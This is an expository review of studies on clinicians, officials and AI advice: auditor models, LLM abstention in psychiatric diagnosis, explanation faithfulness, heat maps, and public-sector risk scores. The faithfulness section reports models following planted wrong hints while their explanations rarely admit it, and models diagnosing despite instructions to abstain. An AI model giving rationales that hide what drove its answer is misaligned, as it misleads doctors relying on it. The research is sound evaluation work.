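A working system must identify bad predictions before anyone knows the outcome. In *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, Brown, Wrenn and colleagues (2026) trained a second model, the auditor, to predict when the first would be wrong or uncertain. They used emergency department records from Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville and a Boston hospital. The two tasks were to predict which arriving patients would die or need intensive care, and which departing patients would return within 30 days. The table gives the AUROC for each task, with a range for the three auditing methods.

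| Task and hospital | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Clinicians with all predictions | Clinicians with some withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival, Vanderbilt | 0.772 | 0.868 | 0.796 | 0.773–0.784 |
| Arrival, Boston | 0.804 | 0.881 | 0.837 | 0.806–0.811 |
| Departure, Vanderbilt | 0.905 | 0.814 | 0.814 | 0.905–0.914 |
| Departure, Boston | 0.927 | 0.829 | 0.821 | 0.885–0.917 |

Withholding doubtful predictions helped when the clinicians were better than the AI, mostly by bringing their performance back close to what it was without AI. When the AI was better, withholding removed most of the benefit of its advice. In Boston, clinicians predicting returns would have done better with no AI than with any of the auditors.

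The clinicians' original decisions were real, but Brown and colleagues simulated their responses to the AI. The simulated clinicians changed their minds only when the AI predicted a worse outcome than they had. In those cases, they always changed their minds for certain patients, such as the elderly, and did so 20% of the time for the rest. When the auditor withheld a prediction, the simulated clinicians kept their original decision, which is the assumption that the respiratory study called into question. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that real clinicians may respond to missing predictions. They also warn that clinicians could learn to trust whatever the auditor lets through, which would make them more likely to accept the mistakes it misses.

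Another approach is to predict whether advice will help the person, instead of whether the advice is right. Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Should I stay or should I show?*, define the value of showing advice on a given kind of case as

value = P(person is wrong without advice) − P(person is wrong with advice)

If people misjudge 40% of one kind of case without advice and 30% with it, the advice has a value of 10 percentage points and the system should show it. If advice instead raises their error rate from 10% to 15%, its value is −5 points and the system should withhold it, however confident the model is. Researchers can estimate both rates by giving the same cases to different people, some with advice and some without.

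In a test of telling fraudulent emails from legitimate ones, people were right about 79% of the time without advice and 76% when they always had it. Showing advice only on the roughly 30% of emails where it seemed most valuable raised accuracy to about 81%. A simpler rule, showing advice on the emails with the highest classifier uncertainty, never did better than giving no advice. Giacchetta and colleagues explain that uncertainty measures how hard a case is rather than how much advice will help.

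They then ran experiments with 545 people, comparing advice the system chose to show with advice participants requested. On blurry pictures, accuracy was 80% when the system chose and 77% when participants did. On emails there was no significant difference (82% and 83%), perhaps because participants followed 96% of the advice they requested but only 85% of the advice the system chose to show. The system's estimates of how often people err without advice came from people who worked with no assistance. A hospital using this method would do better to measure those errors among clinicians who know that the system sometimes withholds advice, since that knowledge may change their decisions.

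### Language models that answer anyway

A language model can say that it does not have enough information, but current models often give an answer instead. *Ask Before You Diagnose* (Presacan, Grama and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 1,048 notes from a psychiatric hospital in Romania. Two psychiatrists judged whether each note contained enough information for a diagnosis, and a third settled disagreements. All the models were instructed to abstain if the evidence was insufficient, but most gave a diagnosis for more than 60% of the notes that the psychiatrists considered insufficient, and Gemma-3-27B did so for more than 90%.

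Mistral-3.1-24B abstained more often on these notes, but it also abstained on nearly 60% of the notes that contained enough information. Only about 9% of all notes were insufficient. At these rates, in 1,000 notes, Mistral would withhold more than 500 diagnoses that the evidence supported, while only about 90 notes would lack enough information.

The researchers also revealed the notes one section at a time, starting with the patient's symptoms, so that a model could ask for more. At the first stage, without instructions to do so, GPT-5.4 asked for more information in about a quarter of the cases that needed it, and Gemini 2.5 Flash in fewer than 10%. Premature diagnoses were less accurate than those made with enough evidence. Telling the models that they could ask or abstain reduced premature diagnoses but also made them miss many diagnoses they could have made. The notes came from one hospital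 and the researchers translated them into English, so the exact rates may differ elsewhere, and newer models may do better.

*LLMs (Almost) Never Abstain Under Medical Uncertainty* (Cocchieri, Ragazzi et al., 2026) found the same tendency with medical exam questions. The researchers removed the correct answer from multiple-choice questions and added the option "I abstain". Models rarely chose it, even when the researchers hid the question itself. *Knowing When to Abstain* (Machcha, Yerra et al., 2026) found that models abstained more when given an explicit option to do so. It found little improvement from larger models or more elaborate prompts.

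Asking for more information could be better than abstaining when one more fact would settle the diagnosis. In *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, Yang and Wu (2026) tested three models on 50 synthetic patients, showing them each patient with 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the available evidence. The models could diagnose, ask for one more item or defer to a clinician. At least two models chose different actions in 137 of the 200 situations.

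Yang and Wu tested how one model, Qwen 3.8 27B, performed when it could ask for more evidence as well as diagnose or abstain. Adding the option to ask reduced its wrong diagnoses only from 32 to 30, while its correct ones fell from 105 to 78. This was partly because Qwen asked for more evidence in half of the situations where it already had all of it. Choosing what to ask for also didn't clearly help. Qwen made a diagnosis 68% of the time after receiving the item it had chosen, compared with 57% after a random item, but this difference could be due to chance, and about two-thirds of its diagnoses were correct either way.

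## Whether explanations help people catch errors

A system can show its reasons and let people look for errors, instead of withholding doubtful predictions. Malcom and Smith report in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that the US Food and Drug Administration has asked developers to let clinicians review a model's logic. Some laws also give people a right to an explanation. But an "explanation" may be the model itself, a picture made afterwards or a paragraph of text, and these reveal very different amounts about how the system reached its output.

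### What an explanation reveals

Some models are simple enough to read. Suppose a hospital estimated the risk of sepsis with this formula:

log-odds of sepsis = −4 + 1.5 (if lactate is high) + 1 (if the patient is over 70)

The formula gives a 75-year-old with high lactate log-odds of −1.5, which is a risk of 18%. A doctor can check the sum and see that the formula ignores the patient's temperature. The PSA, the points system for defendants, is readable in the same way. A readable formula shows the whole calculation, but it does not show whether the weights suit local patients or what would happen if treatment lowered the patient's lactate. Predicting the effect of treatment requires a causal model.

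Nobody can read a network with millions of weights like this, so developers explain its output afterwards, often with a heat map if the input is an image. One popular method, Grad-CAM, works out which of the network's internal features raise the score for a diagnosis, then colours the parts of the image where those features are active. The map shows where the network found its evidence but not what the evidence was, so a highlighted patch on a chest X-ray could mean fluid in the lung or the rib in front of it. *Automated Skin Lesion and Cancer Detection Using Computer Vision* warns that some heat maps change substantially after small changes to the image, and that Grad-CAM may colour a broad region rather than a precise structure.

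A language model can also write out reasons for an answer. Such a rationale is faithful if it describes what determined the answer. It can be persuasive without being faithful, because a model that has learned from millions of well-argued texts can write a persuasive argument even for a wrong answer. Sometimes the rationale comes from a different model, which received the prediction but had no part in making it.

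Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, tested whether AI models' explanations reflect how the models reached their answers, using 100 questions in the style of US medical licensing exams. ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered between 86% and 92% of them correctly. When the researchers added a hint that named a wrong option as correct, ChatGPT chose that option 74% of the time, Claude 80% and Gemini 85%. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint in about half of these cases, and the other two models' explanations almost never did. A doctor who includes a suspected diagnosis in a question might sway a model in the same way, then mistake its agreement for an independent second opinion.

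In another test, Afolabi and colleagues removed the stated reasoning steps one at a time. Only about 10% of the removals changed the answer, which they take as a sign that the models often justified answers after the fact. This evidence is weaker than that from the hint test, because a diagnosis that rests on four good reasons should not change when any one of them is removed. This may also explain why *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) found that correct clinical answers often scored lower on this kind of faithfulness than incorrect ones. However, *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) cites research that also found made-up justifications on ordinary questions without planted hints, at rates that varied widely between models.

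An unfaithful rationale can still be useful. If the rationale is that a mole has an irregular border, a dermatologist can look at the border. This tests the answer, even though it reveals nothing about how the model works.

### Heat maps and a biased model

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested heat maps on 457 clinicians in 13 US states. As in their later study of deferral, the clinicians judged written cases of acute respiratory failure. Without AI, their accuracy was 73.0%. Each then saw three patients with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a deliberately biased one, which might, for example, assign a high risk of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. About half also saw a heat map on the chest X-ray.

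| Change in accuracy compared with no AI | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The heat maps reduced the harm from the biased model by an estimated 2.3 points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). The study found no clear protection, but its results are also consistent with the maps preventing more than half of the harm.

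Malcom and Smith report that some of the maps highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. A clinician who noticed this had good reason to ignore the prediction, but few seem to have drawn that conclusion. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that two-thirds of the participants did not know that AI could be systematically biased by patients' demographics. Many may therefore not have known what a suspicious map would look like.

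Heat maps may add little even when nobody has tampered with the model. A review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with AI predictions, and 88.5% with predictions and heat maps. The gain from adding heat maps could be due to chance. The review rated only eight of the papers it covered, or 16%, as having a low risk of bias.

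Explanations designed to resemble a dermatologist's did somewhat better. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists averaged 79.9% accuracy with predictions alone and 82.7% when they also saw explanations. With the explanations, 34 of the dermatologists improved and 20 got worse.

### Written rationales for skin disease

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared heat maps with written rationales. Nature Medicine published the study in August 2026. The final counts were 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians, according to the published version's abstract, which Stanford University lists.

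The lay people each judged whether the skin marks in 12 photographs were melanomas or harmless moles. The AI was right about 10 of the 12. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four displays. One showed only the AI's prediction, and the other three added either a heat map, similar images with the same diagnosis, or a rationale written by GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can read images.

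| Change in lay people's accuracy | All images | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence | +4.8 points | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heat map | +5.5 points | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +6.3 points | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written rationale | +7.7 points | +13.4 | −21.1 |

The rationales made people follow the AI more, whether it was right or wrong. They still produced the highest overall accuracy, because the AI was usually right. If the effects in the table stayed the same, rationales would lead to higher average accuracy than the plain prediction whenever the AI was right more than about 58% of the time. But most of the improvement with AI came from recognising harmless moles rather than melanomas, and mistakes about melanomas matter more.

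The physicians had the harder task of naming the disease in a photograph without a list of options. Without AI, their first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time. Accuracy rose by 25.8 percentage points with the prediction and confidence, and by 17.7 points with a written rationale. Reports of the study, including Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, say physicians did best with the prediction alone. But that display also showed the model's confidence, and the display's advantage over rationales could easily be due to chance (p = 0.268).

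When the AI was wrong, its advice hardly changed the physicians' accuracy. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the physicians' expertise, but part of the reason may be that the physicians would have got few of those cases right without the AI. If they would have got 11.5% right on their own, following the AI every time could lower their accuracy by at most 11.5 percentage points. The lay people were right about 70% of the time without AI, so their accuracy could drop much more.

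Rationales did have one benefit for physicians, which was that their confidence matched their accuracy more closely. The correlation between the two was 0.49 with rationales and 0.08 without AI. A physician who knows which diagnoses are uncertain can order a test or refer the patient, even if the initial diagnosis is no more accurate.

### Step-by-step reasoning in radiology

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, April 2026) reported a more favourable result. The researchers gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases each from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, with a short description and at least one scan per case. One group had no AI. The others saw GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, its diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning, or five possible diagnoses ranked by likelihood, with a short justification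 for each.

| | Plain answer | Step-by-step reasoning | List of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's first diagnosis correct | 75% | 80% | 65% |
| Radiologists' accuracy compared with no AI | +5.0 points | +12.2 points | +2.5 points |
| Radiologists who gave GPT-4's diagnosis when it and its explanation were wrong | 30.6% | 30.4% | 80.0% |
| Radiologists who gave GPT-4's diagnosis when it was right but its explanation was wrong | 81.2% | 94.0% | 75.0% |

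Radiologists shown step-by-step reasoning scored 7.2 points higher than those shown the plain answer (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2). Spitzer and colleagues think the reasoning helped radiologists recognise GPT-4's mistakes. The comparison with the list of five fits that explanation, but the comparison with the plain answer does not, because radiologists in both of those groups gave GPT-4's wrong diagnosis equally often.

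Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also helped it diagnose one more of the 20 cases correctly, which could account for up to 5 points of the 7.2-point advantage. The advantage remained after the researchers adjusted for whether each diagnosis and explanation was correct. But in the cases where all three formats were equally right or wrong, accuracy was 94.0% with the reasoning and 89.6% with the plain answer, and the reasoning had no significant effect. Spitzer and colleagues point out that this comparison leaves out the cases where AI support mattered most.

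The groups were also small, with 23 radiologists seeing the reasoning and 24 seeing the plain answer, so a few unusually good radiologists could have shifted the result. The advantage over the plain answer was no longer statistically significant after adjustment for differences in experience and computer skills (p = 0.081).

The result for the list of five also needs careful interpretation, because a radiologist who gave the same wrong diagnosis as GPT-4 may have reached it independently, and the formats did not fail on the same cases. Still, 80% is far above 30%. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list makes people less likely to think of diagnoses it leaves out, a risk that would also apply to prediction sets.

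### Why the studies disagree

The results are more consistent on catching errors than on overall accuracy. Heat maps did not clearly protect clinicians from the biased model, rationales made lay people worse at rejecting wrong answers, and radiologists shown step-by-step reasoning were about as likely as before to repeat wrong answers. The radiologists' gain in accuracy seems to have come mostly from getting better answers and accepting more of the right ones.

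Expertise probably explains some of the rest. Xu and colleagues gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students, who deferred to the AI more than the physicians did. In Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, Xu says that an expert can compare an explanation with existing knowledge, while a less experienced person may treat the explanation as part of the evidence. The study counted people as deferential if they got wrong every case that the AI got wrong. Each person saw only two or three such cases, so someone who ignored the AI but found those cases difficult would also be counted. Some of the students' apparent deference may have been lack of knowledge.

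The rationales also differed. GPT-4 explained its own diagnoses to the radiologists. In the skin study, a separate network made the prediction and GPT-4V then justified it, under instructions that may have encouraged a confident tone. In one case, the network mistook a mole for melanoma, and GPT-4V wrote that "the shape of one half does not match the other half". Asymmetry is a real sign of melanoma, but many harmless moles are slightly uneven, and a lay person doesn't know how much unevenness is a warning sign. The rationales shown to the radiologists cited facts from the case description, such as long-standing blindness in one eye, and findings on scans, which radiologists read for a living.

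Being able to check a claim is not always enough to catch an error. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians answered 16 questions each. They then saw a language model's answer with links to guidelines, textbooks and case reports, judged whether each source supported it, and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The table covers questions on which only the physician or only the AI was right at first.

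| | A source seemed to support the AI | No source seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| AI right, physician wrong: physician switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| AI wrong, physician right: physician kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Checking the sources was worthwhile. On questions that three physicians rated, the AI was right 93% of the time when most of them saw support for its answer and 66% of the time when they did not. It was reasonable for physicians to trust a supported answer, but they risked accepting a mistake when a source seemed to support it. The study did not randomly assign support, so it cannot show that the sources caused physicians to change their minds. The questions with misleading sources may have been harder, or physicians may have seen support because the answer had already convinced them.

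A study of chest X-rays, *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking*, suggests that verifiable explanations encourage people to examine the image. But the AI was wrong about the same X-rays for every participant, so the study cannot fully separate the effect of wrong advice from the effect of a difficult image.

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Another way to reduce over-reliance is to make people consider the evidence for themselves, which *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) contrasts with explaining the system. In the simplest version, people give their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's. Xu and colleagues recommend this, arguing that people who see the AI's answer first tend to anchor on it.

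Their own evidence for this is mixed. They randomly assigned participants either to judge first and then see the AI's answer, or to see it first and then reconsider with the answer hidden. Among lay people, the share who counted as deferential was 8.4 percentage points higher when they saw the AI's answer first, but this difference could be due to chance. Among physicians, the largest increase was 19 points, among those who saw written rationales. Final accuracy was similar in both groups whichever order they followed. The published abstract says only that showing the AI's diagnosis first "may lead to stronger anchoring bias".

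By contrast, Spitzer and colleagues cite a finding that diagnostic suggestions improve accuracy when they arrive before physicians have formed a view, but do little afterwards. A doctor who has already settled on an answer may defend it, and so rely on the AI too little rather than too much. But *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI improved diagnosis over conventional resources, whether it gave the first opinion or the second.

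Answering before seeing the AI's advice does not reliably stop people from abandoning a correct answer, either. All the physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study answered first, yet when they were right and the AI was wrong, they abandoned their correct answer in 17 of 48 cases. Answering first also cannot explain the radiologists' success with step-by-step reasoning, because they gave only one diagnosis per case.

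Asking first does have a practical advantage. It gives a hospital the records it needs to calibrate a model to its clinicians' own confidence.

### Explaining the uncertainty itself

Most explanations give reasons for a prediction, but a doctor might learn more from reasons to doubt it, especially if they suggest which test to order next. *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (Wang, Duell and colleagues, August 2026) presents a method for giving such reasons.

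Their network compresses a patient's data into a few internal features and uses these to make its prediction. A second network tries to rebuild the original data from the same features. It learned to do this on the training cases, so it should do badly on unfamiliar patients. The uncertainty score adds up the errors, giving more weight to the measurements that matter most to the prediction:

uncertainty = Σ_j w_j × |x_j − x̂_j|

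Here x_j is a measurement, x̂_j is the rebuilt value and w_j is the weight. Each term in the sum is that measurement's share of the uncertainty. In one example, the network wrongly predicted lung cancer in a 71-year-old man, with an uncertainty of 0.916. His smoking status contributed 0.48 of this. An oncologist commented that the model needed data on how much he smoked.

The method did not test whether more detail would settle the diagnosis. A large rebuilding error shows only that a value is unusual given the rest of the record. The score is also a poor measure of aleatoric uncertainty, because the network may rebuild a common set of measurements perfectly even when the outcome is very unpredictable.

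Wang and colleagues tested the explanations on five medical experts, who looked at nine images of blood cells. For each image, the experts saw the model's prediction and uncertainty score and said how much they agreed. They then saw an explanation of the uncertainty and said whether it had changed their confidence. The model was wrong about six of the images, three with high uncertainty and three with low.

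When shown only the scores, the experts agreed with the wrong predictions in 12 of 30 responses. If the responses were independent, the true rate could be anywhere from about 25% to 58%, but the range is probably wider because the same five people answered about the same six images. The explanations tended to raise the experts' confidence in correct predictions and lower it in wrong predictions with high uncertainty. The effect was mixed for wrong predictions with low uncertainty, which are the most dangerous kind, and confidence in them rose in four of the 15 responses.

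Everyone saw the score before the explanation, so some of the changes in confidence could have come from looking at the image a second time. The experts also knew that the researchers were asking about the explanation's influence, which may have encouraged them to report some influence. The test recorded changes in confidence instead of new diagnoses, so it does not show whether the explanations would have helped the experts correct errors.

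## Risk scores in public agencies

Public agencies use predictive systems to help choose which families to investigate, which students to support and which defendants to release. The models usually produce a probability, but few officials act on it directly. Agencies often convert it into a score, a colour or a flag before a caseworker or judge sees it.

| Agency | Prediction | Main records | What officials see | What follows |
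|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin schools | Graduation on time | Test scores, absences, discipline, family income, race, school | Green, yellow or red | The state advises schools to help red students first |
| Allegheny County's child-abuse hotline, 2016–17 | A new report, or foster care | Past contact with child welfare, courts and health services | A score from 1 to 20, with a "mandatory" label on some high scores | A worker needs a supervisor's approval to leave a labelled case alone |
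| A Colorado county's child-welfare teams | Foster care within two years | Mostly past contact with child welfare | A score from 1 to 20, with a probability in the corner of the screen | The team decides |
| Courts that use the PSA | Missed court dates, new arrests, new violent arrests | Age and criminal history | Two scores from 1 to 6, a flag for violence and a recommendation | The judge decides |
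| Dutch tax authority | Risk in childcare benefit claims | Nationality, among others | A flag | An employee checks the claim |

The scores from 1 to 20 rank cases by predicted risk rather than measure the risk itself, and each score covers a twentieth of cases. In the Colorado county, the predicted chance of foster care was below 0.5% for a child who scored 1, 14% for a score of 15 and 48% for a score of 20, so the predicted risk more than triples over the last five steps. Grimon and Mills (2025) found in *Better Together?* that workers seem to have discussed only the score, although they could also see the probability.

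### School dropout warnings in Wisconsin

Wisconsin launched its Dropout Early Warning System in 2012. It estimates the probability that a student in grades 5 to 8 will finish high school on time, and counsellors use the results to decide which incoming ninth graders to look at first. According to The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* (2023), schools receive a list twice a year that marks each student green for low risk, yellow for moderate or red for high.

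Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) explain in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* how the system assigns the colours. It puts a margin of error around each probability, about 3 percentage points either way for nearly every student. A student gets red if the whole range is below 78.5%, green if it is all above, and yellow if the range includes 78.5%. Yellow therefore means that the student's probability could be on either side of the threshold, but a counsellor who reads "moderate risk" would be unlikely to guess that.

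The system ranks students by risk fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.80 for about 215,000 eighth-graders. Nearly 97% of students labelled green graduated on time, compared with 83% of those labelled yellow. Even among students labelled red, or high-risk, about 70% graduated on time.

The probabilities themselves are much less accurate, and a 3-point margin does not reflect how far off they can be. Among students with an 80% graduation rate, the system put the probability of graduating at about 35% for White students and about 60% for non-White students. Perdomo and colleagues call the overall miscalibration benign because students with higher scores still graduate more often. But a school that helped the lowest-scoring students first would reach White students before non-White students who were just as likely to drop out.

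The researchers tested whether the labels helped by comparing students just on either side of each cut-off, who should be nearly alike apart from the colour of their label. Getting red instead of yellow raised the chance of graduating on time by an estimated 4.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.0 to 11.6), and getting yellow instead of green raised it by an estimated 2.2 points (−2.7 to 7.1). These results are compatible with no benefit and with a large one. They cover only students near a cut-off, so they do not show whether the system helped those in the most trouble.

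Perdomo and colleagues cite a randomised trial of early-warning systems that covered 73 schools and about 38,000 students in three Midwestern states. After a year, schools with a system had slightly less chronic absence, but the trial found no effect on suspensions or low grades. One possible reason is that a warning does not itself provide help, such as tutoring. Wisconsin leaves each school to decide what to do for students flagged as high risk, and Perdomo and colleagues suggest that schools may lack the guidance and resources to do much.

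### Wrong scores at a child-abuse hotline

A software fault in Allegheny County showed how officials respond to wrong scores in real cases. The county introduced its screening tool in August 2016. Two models predicted whether each child would be reported again and whether they would enter foster care. The worker saw the highest score for any child in the family. For a time, the live system wrongly filled in some facts as zero, so some families got the wrong score. Most of the errors were small.

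*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores that workers saw with the scores they should have seen. The paper first checked that workers were using the tool. The share of reports they sent for investigation stayed at about 45% after the tool was introduced, but among cases whose correct score warranted the "mandatory" label, it rose from 58% to 71%.

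Workers partly corrected for the wrong scores. They referred 66% of all cases labeled mandatory to investigators, but only 57% of those labeled mandatory by mistake. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, they referred almost 60% of the families whose score was too low, and about 30% of the others. Investigators' later decisions supported those choices. More than half of the investigated families whose score was too low later received services, compared with 15% of the others in that range.

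Workers were better at catching scores that were too low than scores that were too high. Outside the top range, they investigated families with inflated scores about as often as families with correct ones. They also investigated most families mistakenly given a mandatory label, although some of those families may have needed an investigation anyway.

The hotline workers had advantages that many participants in vignette studies lack. They heard the call, which the model did not use, and could look up the correct family history. They had also learned to screen calls before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether workers who have had the scores since they started the job would do as well.

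The county later removed the prediction of new reports from the tool. Its human services department explains in *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024) that it did so because a high score could reflect something other than serious abuse or neglect. Before the change, a worker who saw a score of 18 could not tell from the number alone whether a foster placement or only another report was likely.

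### Two trials in child protection

Grimon and Mills ran a randomised trial of a similar tool in the Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022. Teams of about five workers met each weekday morning to decide which reports to investigate. They could look up a score for roughly half of the households, chosen at random. The trial covered 4,681 children, and the teams wrote down the score in at least 73% of the cases where it was available. Grimon and Mills then used statewide hospital records to look for signs of harm.

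| Outcome per child | Average without the score | Change with the score | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined harm index | 0 | −0.05 standard deviations | 0.046 |
| Injury admissions | 0.166 | −21% | 0.068 |
| Urgent admissions | 0.543 | −13% | 0.112 |
| Admissions that doctors coded as maltreatment | 0.012 | −16% | 0.585 |

All six kinds of hospital visit in the index became less common, but the evidence of a fall in any single kind is weak. For injuries, for example, the confidence interval runs from a fall of about 43% to a rise of about 2%. The researchers chose the six outcomes in advance, but not how to combine them. The effect on the index remained when they combined the outcomes in other ways, although it was only borderline for a simple count of visits.

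The teams did not achieve this by following the score. They investigated about the same share of families with or without it, and they did not investigate high-scoring children more often. Their notes suggest that the score summarised a family's history, which left more time to discuss whether the new allegation showed that something had changed. If this explanation is right, the tool was more useful as a summary than as a forecast. A well-designed summary without a score might then have helped too, but the trial did not test one.

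The score may also have reduced unequal treatment. Without it, teams investigated Black children with below-average scores at a rate 60 percentage points higher than other children with similar scores, but the rates were similar when teams had the score. However, the trial included only 170 Black children, and some groups in this comparison may have had as few as 23 children.

In a second trial, officials did respond to high scores. Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, studied 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County, where supervisors decide which cases need closer attention. Showing supervisors a score increased foster placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk. It also reduced later reports of maltreatment and did not detectably widen racial disparities. Fewer reports may mean less abuse, but they may also occur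 because the people who made the earlier reports no longer see a child who is in foster care. The Colorado trial avoids much of this problem by using hospital records, and it found no clear change in new reports.

### Bail decisions with and without a score

After an arrest, a US judge may release a defendant on a promise to return or require cash bail, a deposit the defendant must pay to get out. Courts that use the PSA give the judge its scores and a recommendation based on a local rule for combining those scores. Two randomised trials have compared judges' decisions with and without this information. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 cases from Dane County, Wisconsin. Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Score*, published data on 9,855 first arrests in four Utah counties, where judges decide from paper files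 without a hearing.

| | Dane County, no score | Dane County, with score | Utah, no score | Utah, with score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSA recommended release without cash bail | 64% | 65% | 66% | 64% |
| Judge released without cash bail | 75% | 74% | 18% | 24% |
| Judge's decision matched the recommendation | 70% | 76% | 42% | 48% |

In both places, seeing the score moved judges about 6 percentage points closer to its recommendations. The effect on defendants depended on how lenient the judges already were. Dane County's judge was more lenient than the PSA recommended and changed decisions in both directions, so the share of people released hardly changed. Utah's judges were much harsher than the PSA recommended and released more people when they saw the score.

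Agreeing with a score more often does not make a decision better. The difficulty is that nobody can observe whether a defendant who had to pay bail would have stayed out of trouble without it. Suppose a decision counts as wrong if the judge releases someone who is then arrested, or requires bail from someone who would not have been. The error rate is

P(released, then arrested) + P(would not be arrested if released) − P(released, not arrested)

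The last two terms together give the share of defendants who had to pay bail needlessly. The middle term is unknown, but random assignment makes it the same on average with and without the score. The middle term therefore cancels when researchers subtract one error rate from the other, and they can calculate the difference from the defendants the judge released.

By this measure, the score did not improve the Dane County judge's decisions. Following the PSA's recommendation alone would have led to worse decisions than the judge's, mainly because more people would have had bail imposed on them when they did not need it. A large language model also did worse than the judge. An earlier analysis of the same trial, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), found that the score had little overall effect on decisions or on defendants' behaviour, but found hints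 that it made the judge more lenient with women and stricter with high-risk men. Grimon and Mills note that the trial tested only one judge.

The published tables imply that in Utah about 16% of defendants were rearrested within two years when judges had no score, and about 17% when they had one. That difference could easily be due to chance, although an increase of 2 percentage points is also possible. The score led to more releases without a clear rise in arrests. These figures do not measure time spent in jail, because some defendants pay bail and others remain in custody for other reasons after a judge waives it.

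Like other risk scores, the PSA does not predict how the intervention would change the outcome. Imai and colleagues point out that bail might prevent a new arrest for one defendant but make a new arrest more likely for another with the same score. The second defendant might lose his job because he was jailed, for example.

Trials of this kind may also miss what happens once a tool is no longer new. *Human-AI Interactions in Public-Sector Decision-Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022) describes Stevenson's study of Kentucky, which made pretrial risk assessment compulsory in 2011. Releases rose at first, but the increase almost disappeared within a few years. By contrast, Liu and colleagues report that pretrial detention in New Jersey fell by 67% after the state adopted algorithmic assessment in 2017, but they warn that the effects of such tools are hard to separate from those of wider reforms.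 *Man and machine* (2026), a review of the evidence from courts, concludes that risk assessments have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority used a learning algorithm to select childcare benefit claims for closer checks, partly on the basis of nationality. Employees reviewed the flagged claims by hand and could ask families for more information. According to Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, the authority wrongly accused families of fraud, most of them with dual nationality, and demanded repayments of up to tens of thousands of euros. Some families went bankrupt or broke apart. A parliamentary inquiry published its report in December 2020, and the government resigned the next month.

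The human check did not protect these families. The Dutch data protection authority ruled that both the automated selection and the officials' own investigations were discriminatory. Flags also affect which claims get checked. Even a fair employee who reviewed only flagged claims would find errors mostly among the kinds of families the algorithm had chosen, and would miss errors in the rest.

In three experiments, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested two explanations for such failures: that officials defer to an algorithm more than they would to a person, and that they follow advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. Participants imagined that they sat on a school board and had to let one of three teachers go. They saw a written evaluation of each teacher and a score from 1 to 10 for expected performance. Some learned that the score came from an algorithm, and others that it came from human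 consultants. In every case, the teacher with the lowest score had a more favorable written evaluation than one of the others, so participants had to choose whether to rely on the scores or the evaluations.

In the second and third experiments, the lowest-scoring teacher had either a typical Dutch surname or a Moroccan one. The table shows the share of participants who followed the score and dismissed that teacher.

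| | 605 citizens | 904 citizens | 1,345 civil servants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score from an algorithm | 11.5% | 10.8% | 4.8% |
| Score from human experts | 11.9% | 9.5% | 8.6% |
| Teacher has a Dutch name | – | 8.6% | 8.3% |
| Teacher has a Moroccan name | – | 12.3% | 5.0% |

The rows on names include only participants of Dutch descent, 792 citizens and 1,203 civil servants.

None of the experiments found extra deference to algorithms, and civil servants followed the algorithm significantly less often than they followed the human experts (p = 0.006). The results on stereotypes conflict. Citizens were more likely to dismiss the low-scoring teacher when she had a Moroccan name, though the evidence is weak (p = 0.083, or 0.042 in the one-sided test that the researchers had planned). In the third experiment, civil servants were less likely to dismiss her when she had a Moroccan name (p = 0.020).

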